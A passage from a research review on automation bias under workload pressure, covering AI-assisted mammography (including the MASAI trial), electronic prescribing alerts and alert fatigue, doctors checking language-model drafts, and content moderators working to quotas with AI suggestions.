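
The link between volume and errors is still the best evidence in these records that busy radiologists are less accurate. It may understate the effect, because busy shifts probably include more simple scans. But the researchers chose the cutoffs that separated the groups most clearly, which tends to exaggerate differences. They also did not adjust for shift length, which ranged from 6 to 12 hours, so some of the extra errors may come from working longer rather than faster.

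Based on these results, Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift. Existing guidelines allow more. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommends up to six CT or MRI scans an hour, which would permit 54 in a nine-hour shift. Its Japanese counterpart recommends up to four an hour, which would permit 36. The American College of Radiology has issued no such guideline.

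Reading times are even harder to interpret than shift volumes. Imaging Technology News (2023) describes an analysis in which errors on brain and spine scans were more likely when volume was high (odds ratio 1.27), but also when radiologists spent longer on a scan (odds ratio 1.18). Difficult scans take longer and are easier to get wrong, so a long reading time may be a sign of difficulty. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* reports a smaller comparison, which included only 27 CT scans, in which radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on CT scans with errors and 25.0 minutes on the others.

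One way around this is to compare how long different radiologists spend on scans they consider normal. *Computed tomographic colonography* made this comparison for bowel scans, which radiologists check for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. Radiologists who spent longer on normal scans found slightly more polyps overall. A 16% increase in reading time went with only a 1% increase in the detection rate, a far weaker relationship than Sokolovskaya's experiment would suggest. But these radiologists, like the screeners in Hologic's trial, had chosen their own pace, and the fast ones may have been more skilled.

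### Studies that measure both AI and reading time

Few studies vary both an AI system's errors and radiologists' workload or speed. A direct test would compare correct and incorrect AI output, each at a normal pace and a faster one. The study of pathologists working with a ten-second countdown came close, though the AI's errors were real ones, not introduced by the researchers. Most mammography studies only record reading times with and without AI.

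In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence*, the average time to read an examination fell from 21 seconds without AI to 13 seconds with it. Sensitivity fell by 7%, and specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers did not recall, rose by 28%. Reading faster could have caused the loss of sensitivity. Or readers may have finished sooner because the AI made them more willing to call an image normal, which would also explain the higher specificity.

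AI does not always make reading faster. An eye-tracking study described in *Sharper screening* found no significant difference in reading time, which averaged 30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 seconds without it. Sensitivity and specificity were also similar. Readers looked at a smaller area of the breast with AI, and RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes this as a benefit because they could give more attention to suspicious areas. But if the AI misses a cancer, the cancer may be in the area that readers skip.

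In the Nottingham study, readers took a median of 25 seconds when the AI made no marks and 34 seconds when it made four or more. With no marks to check, a reader has a reason to move on sooner. A deadline might therefore reduce accuracy most on unmarked images, where readers could stop searching, much as the screeners in Indianapolis stopped looking beyond the fields the machine had selected. These studies do not test this prediction, because nobody in them had to read faster.

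### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence against a pessimistic view of AI in radiology comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which radiologists using AI had less work and found more cancers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report on nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest.

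| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists thus did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers for each woman screened, with almost no increase in false alarms.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

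Some coverage overstates the result for interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says that AI reduced them by 12%. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.65 to 1.18, which ranges from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it did.

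AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer women had interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Radiologists probably caught many of them early, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the least dangerous kind of early cancer, which counts against the idea that AI mainly found harmless disease.

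The radiologists may still have been subject to automation bias despite these results. An aid that helps on the many cases it gets right can improve results overall while doing harm on the few it gets wrong, as in Skitka's flight simulation. For some of the 82 women with interval cancers, the AI may have scored a mammogram as low-risk and a radiologist who saw the score may have cleared it too readily.

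The designers wanted the score to influence radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an image was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. This uses the prevalence effect. But the designers also hid the AI's marks until the end of each reading, so radiologists had to search the image themselves first. Radiologists could also overrule the AI. They were told to recall women in the highest-risk 1% unless the AI was obviously wrong, but they recalled only 39% of them.

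MASAI did not test the effect of a lighter or heavier workday. The same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups, and each rolled a die before every session to decide which group to read. The fall in workload was measured in readings, not hours, and nobody asked the radiologists to use AI to read faster. The trial therefore shows that one radiologist with AI can replace two without it at the pace these radiologists kept. Most of them were highly experienced, and 11 of the 16 read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

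### What happens to the time saved

A screening programme that adopted the MASAI procedure could spend some of the saved time on high-risk examinations. At 30 seconds a reading, roughly the time in the eye-tracking study, the 48,444 readings saved come to about 400 hours. A tenth of that would give each of the 3,800 high-risk examinations another 38 seconds. If the AI's marks and scores draw attention to the right women, the extra time should help radiologists find more cancers or raise fewer false alarms.

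The programme could instead keep its radiologists equally busy and screen more women. The 109,692 readings that covered about 53,000 women under the standard procedure would cover about 95,000 with AI. Detection need not suffer, because each radiologist could still read at the same pace as before. However, the radiologists would have no spare time to cover for a staff shortage or a difficult week, and most mammograms would no longer have a second reader to catch what the first missed.

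Detection is more likely to suffer if managers expect radiologists to read faster because they have AI. The results from MASAI would then no longer apply. Sokolovskaya's and Alberdi's findings together give reason to worry that rushing would make radiologists miss more cancers, and that the software might also discourage them from looking for cancers it had not marked.

An unchanged target can have the same effect if software removes the easy cases. Suppose that 100 scans include 90 easy ones that take 20 seconds each and 10 hard ones that take three minutes each. Together they take an hour, or an average of 36 seconds each. If software handles half of the easy scans without a radiologist, the other 55 take 45 minutes, and the average rises to 49 seconds. A radiologist still held to 100 scans an hour would have to read those 55 in 33 minutes.

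Removing easy cases also makes cancer less rare among the remaining scans, which could make radiologists more alert. Jeremy Wolfe, who led the 2005 experiment on rare targets, doubts this would help much in breast screening. He told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have breast cancer, and that removing half the scans would raise the share to only 0.8%.

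There is more speculation than evidence about which of these uses will prevail. Hernström and colleagues expect AI to free radiologists for complex work with patients, and Gommers told ecancer that it might shorten waiting times, but MASAI did not track what radiologists did with the time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that guidelines now also recommend mammograms for women in their forties and early seventies, which will add to the workload of programmes that already lack radiologists. Cervical screening provides a precedent for higher volume. The FDA allowed screeners twice as many slides a day once they had a machine to select the fields, but most of the laboratories in the survey that Elsheikh cites stayed well below that limit.

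## Prescribing alerts under interruption and repetition

Unlike most of the radiology studies, an experiment on electronic prescribing varied both the software's errors and the demands on the user. The faulty software caused many errors, but extra demands did not increase this effect.

When a doctor orders a medicine on a computer, the software can check the order against the patient's record and rules about doses, allergies and drug combinations. If it detects a problem, it shows an alert, and the doctor can remove the medicine or override the alert. A missing alert can lead to an omission error, in which the doctor prescribes a dangerous medicine, and a false alert can lead to a commission error, in which she withholds a safe medicine that the patient needs.

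### An experiment with 120 medical students

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each patient had a short history and a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for them. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. Students could look up any medicine in a drug reference built into the software. The researchers told them the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, so they should always check.

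Each student treated three patients without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with faulty ones. The faulty software missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead. In each set, one case was simple, with three medicines to prescribe. Another was equally simple, but the software interrupted the student with a dose calculation. The third was complex, with eight medicines and more medical details to consider.

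| | Simple | Simple, interrupted | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prescribed the dangerous medicine** | | | |
| No alerts | 45.8% | 54.8% | 48.3% |
| Correct alerts | 7.5% | 8.2% | 9.2% |
| Faulty alerts | 79.2% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| **Left out the safe medicine** | | | |
| No alerts | 3.3% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| Faulty alerts | 69.2% | 59.5% | 64.2% |

Compared with no alerts, faulty alerts raised omission errors by 33.3 percentage points in simple cases, 24.5 in interrupted cases and 26.7 in complex ones. They raised commission errors by 65.8, 53.5 and 51.7 points. Lyell and colleagues report these differences as plain percentages, which makes the rise in omission errors in simple cases look smaller than it is. Those errors rose from 45.8% to 79.2%, a relative increase of 73%, compared with 26% in Goddard's pooled estimate.

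The alerts would still be worth having if they were usually right. Students made 320 prescribing errors of all kinds without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with faulty ones. If the proportion of faulty cases didn't change how students behaved, they would make fewer errors with the alerts than without them as long as the software was faulty in less than about 40% of cases. This estimate treats all errors as equally serious, from a forgotten tablet to a lethal drug combination.

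### Why extra demands made no difference

Faulty alerts in this experiment did, if anything, less harm in the more demanding cases, contrary to what Challen and colleagues would expect of busy people. They raised omission errors by about 7 points less in complex cases than in simple ones. If we treat every answer as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 23 points less to 10 points more, so the estimate is not precise enough to rule out greater harm in complex cases.

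Part of the explanation may be that the simple cases were already hard. Without alerts, students missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines in them, and Lyell and colleagues suspect that the complex cases were not different enough to raise the error rate. With faulty alerts, students missed 79% even in the simple cases, which left little room to do worse.

The interruptions were also mild. After finishing the dose calculation, students could see their half-completed order on the screen and take as long as they liked to remember what they were doing. Interruptions came only while students were viewing drug information, and the researchers excluded cases in which no interruption occurred, which removed 36 of 120 cases without alerts but only 4 of 120 with faulty alerts. If the excluded cases were mostly ones in which students never looked anything up, the remaining cases without alerts came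 from unusually careful students. This should have exaggerated the harm from faulty alerts in interrupted cases, yet the measured harm was smaller than in uninterrupted cases.

The students had no time limit, so they could spend longer on longer lists. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed how students in the same experiment used the drug reference. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for a simple case and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a complex one, or about 55 and 41 seconds per medicine. A ward doctor with patients waiting might not have the extra time.

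But among students who opened the reference at all, the share of time they spent reading it fell from 34% in simple cases to 20% in complex ones. Based on the median times, they read for roughly a minute in either kind of case, or 18 seconds per medicine in simple cases and 8 in complex ones. Students opened the entry for the dangerous medicine about as often in both, which may be why spending less time per medicine did not lead to more errors. They may have saved time mainly on safe medicines.

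Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera call the result puzzling and suggest that both kinds of case were complex enough to trigger the bias. A simulation that was too relaxed would also produce no difference between the two kinds. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need some cases that students find easy and others with a real deadline.

### Students who made errors had a lower mental load

In a 2018 paper, *The effect of cognitive load and task complexity on automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera tested whether mental overload had caused the errors. Students found the complex cases, which involved extra medicines, significantly more demanding. But students who made omission errors had a significantly lower cognitive load than those who avoided them. There was no difference in load between students who made commission errors and those who did not.

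This finding is evidence against the theory that people miss errors because they have no mental capacity left. The researchers instead think that students who made omission errors put less effort into the task. But as with the similar result in Skitka's flight simulation, the low load may result from not checking, since a student who assumes that no alert means no error has less to think about.

Students often made the wrong decision even after opening the right entry. Among those who opened the entry for the dangerous medicine, 35% still prescribed it when they had no alerts and 46% did so with faulty alerts. About 46% of those who looked up a falsely flagged medicine withheld it, although the entry contradicted the alert. Some of these errors must come from inexperience, since about a third of the students who opened the entry for the dangerous medicine missed the danger without any alerts.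 The rest may be cases of "looking but not seeing", a failure to take in evidence, which Parasuraman and Manzey also described.

### Repeated alerts in New York clinics

Doctors and hospital managers more often complain of the opposite problem, alert fatigue. Clinicians receive so many alerts, many of them irrelevant, that they start to dismiss the important ones too. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening.

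The researchers separated how much work a clinician did from how many reminders she received and how many of these repeated one she had already seen for the same patient that year.

| Difference between clinicians | Change in the rate of accepting reminders | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more visits per year | +1% | 0% to +2% |
| One more reminder per visit | −30% | −40% to −18% |
| 5 points more of the reminders are repeats | −10% | −14% to −5% |

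Clinicians who saw more patients were no more likely to ignore reminders, but those who received more reminders per visit, or more repeated reminders, accepted a smaller share. About a quarter of all reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

The first row is weaker evidence about workload than it appears, because it measures workload in visits per year, which doesn't show how rushed a doctor is in a given hour. A part-time doctor with only ten minutes per patient would count as having a light workload. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure, interruptions or multitasking.

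The second row would make sense if clinicians had a fixed amount of time for reminders in each visit. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted about 19% of them, or 0.62 per visit. If one more reminder lowered that rate by 30%, the clinician would accept about 14% of 4.2 reminders, or 0.57 per visit, so the number accepted would hardly change. However, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders, which does not fit this explanation. Their patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

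Alerts might also lose their effect over time as people see them repeatedly. Ancker and colleagues looked for this in six new reminders and found an early peak followed by a decline in only one. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and the decline may have occurred because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. In an earlier study that they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

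Clinicians overrode repeats of a reminder 88% of the time if they had overridden it the first time, and 52% of the time if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. This could be habit, but often the original reason for overriding will still apply, as when a patient renews prescriptions for two medicines he has safely taken together for years.

### What an override rate measures

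Clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts, according to *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024). A review cited by Ancker and colleagues found override rates of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts, and rates can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Override rates in the New York clinics exceeded 99%.

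Clinicians override some alerts much less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break down the drugs. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), with no clear trend. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before. Subtracting those patients' alerts and overrides from the totals leaves 37 overrides in 949 alerts (4%) for everyone else. Clinicians were evidently not dismissing these alerts by reflex. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again, though that is not always a safe assumption.

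There is no standard way to measure how many overrides are justified. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found high override rates but no consistent measure of alert fatigue, and called for a common definition. Ancker and colleagues did not review whether overrides were appropriate, so their results cannot show whether clinicians who received more reminders made more mistakes.

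The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are only a partial guide to what they do. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode a blood-pressure treatment alert in 742 of 1,243 cases. In 650 of those, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or discuss the matter with the patient. These overrides postponed the check to a better moment only if the doctors remembered to follow up; otherwise, they amounted to dismissing the alert.

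Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* named time pressure, irrelevant alerts and bad timing as causes of fatigue. They quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. The reminders in the New York clinics usually appeared at that moment too.

### How less checking produces both errors

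Too little verification can lead prescribers to accept too many alerts or to dismiss too many. A prescriber who doesn't check an alert still has to respond to it, so she falls back on a default. She accepts alerts if in her experience they are usually right, and dismisses them if most have been irrelevant. People who receive frequent approval requests from AI agents have to settle on a default in the same way.

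Suppose a doctor checks a share v of her alerts and always decides those correctly, and a share p of all alerts are right. Her errors, as a share of all alerts, are

wrongly accepted = (1 − v) × (1 − p), if she accepts the alerts she doesn't check

wrongly dismissed = (1 − v) × p, if she dismisses them

Take 100 alerts of which 10 are right, and suppose that a busy day reduces the share she checks from 60% to 20%.

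| Default for unchecked alerts | Errors, 60% checked → 20% checked | Override rate, 60% checked → 20% checked |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 36 → 72 | 54% → 18% |
| Dismiss | 4 → 8 | 94% → 98% |

Errors double whether doctors accept or dismiss alerts by default, but the override rate falls if they accept and rises if they dismiss, so a hospital cannot tell from that rate alone whether its doctors are checking less. Dismissing leads to far fewer errors in this example, which makes it a tempting habit when most alerts are irrelevant. Whether it is also safer depends on what the eight dismissed warnings were about.

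This may help explain why Lyell's students and Ancker's clinicians behaved so differently. The students, who saw about six alerts each and had been told that the alerts were highly accurate, followed 64% of the false ones. The median clinician in New York received almost 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted almost none. Still, a doctor who dismisses every alert can make the same kind of omission errors as the students. If she assumes that the software will at least warn her about the worst mistakes, she has no reason to look more closely when it shows nothing.

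### Doctors given wrong advice by language models

An alert gives a doctor one warning to accept or dismiss, whereas a language model can write a whole diagnosis or a letter to a patient. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors edited AI-written replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the replies contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor fixed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Nine in ten of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy.

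According to epocrates, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. In roughly another quarter of cases, they must have edited the draft but left the error in. Editing a draft is easy to mistake for verifying it. However, the study did not compare hurried and unhurried doctors, or count the errors doctors make when writing their own replies.

A randomised trial in Pakistan did limit the time. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

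Doctors offered error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed recommendations contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if they did no harm in the other three, the gap in the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the average effect also includes doctors who ignored the advice.

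Training evidently did not make these doctors immune to wrong advice, though the trial had no untrained group to show whether it helped. Both groups had 12.5 minutes per case, so the result doesn't show whether a shorter limit would have made the wrong advice more harmful. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the gap between the groups does not measure the harm from bad advice alone, as was also true in Dratsch's mammography study.

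Clinicians in real consultations have both over-accepted and over-dismissed advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors review 1,469 consultations at 16 Kenyan clinics where staff could ask a language model for advice. The reviewers judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 consultations, and clinicians adopted it at least partly in 67 of these (58%). In 118 consultations, clinicians reduced or removed a risk in their own notes after good advice, but in 362 others they left a risk in place despite helpful guidance. Agweyu and colleagues report 22% uptake of beneficial advice, although these two counts give 25%. They found no patients harmed by the bad advice.

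Clinicians probably followed bad advice more often than good because it took less work. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the 37 cases with major safety concerns and found that in most, the model had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, rather than proposing a new harmful action. A clinician could "adopt" such advice by changing nothing, but she had to rewrite her plan to benefit from good advice. In 62% of all consultations, clinicians made no changes in response to the model. They were working under the normal time pressure of a clinic, but the researchers did not compare busy hours with quiet ones.

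Another trial, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors copied a language model's output. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers take this as strong evidence that doctors were not adopting the chatbot's content directly, but the notes would look just as similar if the doctors had barely read it.

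## Daily targets in content moderation

Content moderators decide whether posts on social media break a platform's rules. Many have targets for both the number of items they review and how often an auditor agrees with their decisions. Journalists have documented these targets in detail, but there is little research on how they affect errors.

### One post, from flag to audit

When someone posts an insult about a religious group, software estimates how likely the post is to break the platform's rules. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports that platforms remove a post immediately if the estimated likelihood is high enough. Trained moderators review less certain cases, posts that users have reported, and appeals against earlier removals.

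Newton (2019), in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, describes how moderators worked at the Phoenix office of Cognizant, a contractor with about 1,000 people moderating content for Facebook. A moderator he calls Miguel opened the next post in the queue, decided whether it broke the rules and, if so, selected the rule it broke. Removing the right post for the wrong reason counted as an error. Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week, and Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of them for audit. A second Cognizant employee reviewed those, and Facebook staff checked some of the reviews.

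### Targets converted into seconds

Miguel reviewed up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. He had no formal quota, but managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s, so in practice he had a quota of about 300.

According to CRN's *Cognizant Getting $200M From Facebook To Moderate Violent Content*, contractors had two 15-minute breaks, a 30-minute lunch and nine minutes of "wellness" time a day. If all of these fell within an eight-hour shift, 411 minutes were left for reviewing:

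| Posts per day | Seconds available per post |
|---|---|
| 400 | 62 |
| 300 | 82 |
| 200 | 123 |

Even on his busiest days, Miguel spent at most 200 minutes making decisions. The number of decisions alone did not force him to work so quickly, but he also needed time to look up rules that changed almost daily. He could ask a more knowledgeable colleague, but that took time too.

How hard a daily target is to meet depends on the type of content. Professional moderators at Snapchat took an average of 18 seconds per text post in Calabrese's experiment, with individual averages from 7 to 45 seconds. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people at TikTok take between 35 and 80 seconds to label a video. A target of 400 a day would be easy to meet with short text posts, but would require almost nine hours of uninterrupted work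 with videos that take 80 seconds each.

Some targets specify hours instead of items. Shortly after Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit over moderators' trauma, The Intercept (2020) reported that many outsourced moderators had to view content for an extra 48 minutes a day, raising their quota from 5.5 hours to 6 hours 18 minutes. The longer quota doesn't shorten the time for each post, but it could make moderators more tired. They said they had used the time left over at the end of the day to recover from what they had seen.

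The companies' replies mostly concerned working conditions. Cognizant said it worked hard to provide a safe and supportive workplace at its office in Tampa, Florida. In October 2019 it told The Verge (2019) that it would stop doing this kind of work over the following year. The Phoenix figures therefore describe a workplace that no longer exists in that form, and more recent accounts of quotas rarely include a number.

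### A score based on agreement

Facebook's target was for its auditors to agree with 95% of the Phoenix moderators' decisions, and the office was at about 92% when Newton wrote. The target in Tampa was 98%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019), and Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that the office regularly missed it.

A weekly sample of 50 or 60 posts is too small to measure one person's accuracy well. If the 95% target applied to each sample of 55, a moderator could have at most two disagreements. A moderator with a long-run agreement rate of exactly 95% would miss the target by chance in about half of all weeks, and even one with a rate of 98% would miss it in about one week in ten. Newton's interviewees said that a few errors a week could cost people their jobs, so moderators had good reason to avoid disagreements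 of any kind.

Miguel did not trust the score. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," he told Newton, and if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision would count as correct. An unsure moderator scores best by predicting what the auditor will say. This can teach the moderator the rules if the auditor knows them better, but it also spreads the auditor's mistakes.

When violations are rare, a moderator can score well without looking at any content. About 10% of the videos in TikTok's training data broke the rules, so someone who marked every video as harmless would agree with a perfect auditor about 90% of the time.

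A machine's label could make the score even less informative. Suppose software pre-fills a label for each post and gets a share e of them wrong. The moderator and the auditor both see the label. They accept all the correct labels, and each independently follows a share f of the wrong ones. They disagree only when exactly one of them follows a wrong label, so

moderator's accuracy = 1 − e × f

agreement with the auditor = 1 − 2 × e × f × (1 − f)

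If the software is wrong on 10% of posts, the results are:

| Share of wrong labels that each person follows | Moderator's accuracy | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 96.8% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 80% | 92% | 96.8% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

In a hypothetical example, a careful team and a careless one can both score 96.8%, and people who never check get a perfect score. The problem largely disappears if auditors judge the post without seeing the label.

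For subjective issues such as sexually suggestive content, TikTok used to have two people label each video independently, and a third decided if they disagreed. TikTok has now replaced one of the first two with a language model that can also interpret video. Chen and colleagues explain that they did not replace both because a second model usually gives the same label as the first, so a vote between them would serve little purpose. The vote would also serve little purpose if the remaining person copied the model's label.

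### Experiments with machine explanations

None of the experiments on AI-assisted moderation described here compared people with and without a daily target, so these experiments can show whether moderators adopt a machine's errors, but not whether a target makes them do it more often.

The most realistic study is Calabrese's, in which 25 professional Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts for hate speech. They saw a third of the posts without an explanation, a third with the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with tags on the offending words that showed, for example, whom the post attacked. The researchers took the explanations from an existing dataset and planted errors in them. Of every 100 posts, 80 broke the rules and had a correct explanation, 10 broke the rules but had a wrong explanation, and 10 were acceptable posts presented as violations.

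Explanations in the form of tags made moderators 1.34 seconds (7.4%) faster per post, while explanations that quoted the rule made no difference to speed. Neither kind significantly changed accuracy.

Overall accuracy is a poor test of automation bias here, because someone who always answered "violation" would have been right on 90% of posts, and the best moderator scored 92% without explanations. The other 10% of posts, which were acceptable, are a better test because a moderator who trusted the machine would have got them wrong. Accuracy on these did not change significantly either. Each condition had about 2,000 such judgments, so a change of more than about three percentage points would probably have been detected, assuming the judgments were independent.

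This is good evidence that experienced moderators can use a machine's explanations without adopting its errors. But the researchers had told them to judge the post and not the explanation, and they had no target to meet. An employer could also raise the target and use up the time saved. At 7.4% less time per post, moderators could review 8% more posts in the same hours, with no extra time to check any of them.

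People without professional experience seem easier to mislead. In *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), 454 online workers judged 30 posts, some with an explanation of the prejudice the post implied. Expert explanations raised accuracy on subtly toxic posts by 7.2 percentage points. A language model's explanations raised it by 2.4 points, although other figures in the paper suggest no gain. When the model described one subtly toxic post as harmless, 39.8% of workers who saw that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation.

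The explanations also slowed workers down, from a median of 10.6 seconds per post to about 15. Moderators with a daily target would have a reason to skip even a good explanation if it added that much time.

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) asked a language model to argue that a tweet was hateful or that it was not, regardless of which was true. They recruited 2,400 people to rate 100 tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Non-hateful tweets averaged 3.16 without an explanation, 3.64 with an argument that they were hateful and 2.73 with an argument that they were not. When people saw both arguments side by side, the average was almost unchanged from the no-explanation rating, at 3.14.

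Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of tweets, but this figure is less convincing. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority verdict of three raters who saw an explanation differed from that of three other raters who saw none. Even if explanations had no effect, two such panels would disagree by chance on about 19% of tweets if each rater had an 80% chance of giving the usual answer. The shift in average ratings is better evidence that one-sided arguments persuade people.

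A machine's suggestions can also reduce people's biases. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 50 people judge disputes between customers and businesses, and their judgments were often biased towards the more powerful side. Suggestions that participants believed came from an AI weakened most of these biases but strengthened a few. The researchers had prepared good suggestions based on real moderators' judgments, so the experiment did not test the effect of bad ones.

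### Moderators who ignore the suggestions

Many moderators say they do not trust their AI tools. The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* reports that Bloomberg interviewed 13 professional moderators in 2025, and all but one said the tools made their work harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a moderation firm in Kazakhstan, said the suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time and that "we don't even look at them."

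A moderator of TikTok videos from sub-Saharan Africa, whom Bloomberg calls Kevin, said the software fails up to 70% of the time. In one video, it pointed to a car's low fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which read 200 kilometres per hour. Kevin corrects such errors and adds detailed labels, which takes time from more urgent problems. Michael Nkoko, who used to work for a Meta contractor, said that wrongful removals by AI led to more appeals while his daily quota stayed in place.

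TikTok told Bloomberg that its use of AI to support moderation was at a very early stage and that new tools had to meet "firm quality benchmarks". Meta said that mistakes made up a small portion of the content it removed.

Ignoring a bad tool can be the fastest way to meet a target. Suppose a moderator needs 30 seconds to judge a video alone and 10 seconds to check a suggestion. If the suggestion is wrong, she must then judge the video from the beginning. When a share p of suggestions is correct, her average time is

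seconds per video = 10 + (1 − p) × 30

If 20% of suggestions are correct, as Kadenova estimated, checking them raises her average time from 30 seconds to 34. If 90% are correct, her average falls to 13 seconds. Checking them saves time only if more than a third are correct. With the more accurate tool, she could work even faster by accepting suggestions without checking them, so the same target that makes moderators ignore a poor tool can also make them defer to a good one.

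Distrust does not always prevent automation bias. If the software fills in a default label, a rushed moderator may leave it even when she suspects it is wrong. Extra effort also discouraged corrections in the labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe. Kevin corrects the labels anyway, but a colleague who is behind on a quota might not.

The interviews are weak evidence about how often any of this happens. Thirteen people is a small sample, the failure rates they give are estimates, and some of them expect AI to take their jobs. But the tools may well be worse in the languages these moderators work in. According to leaked Meta documents cited by the digital rights group EFF, software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. Moderators of English posts may have better tools, and so more reason to rely on them.

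### Meta's move to language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. It said it would introduce the systems once they consistently performed better than its existing methods, and that people would still make the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. In early tests, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

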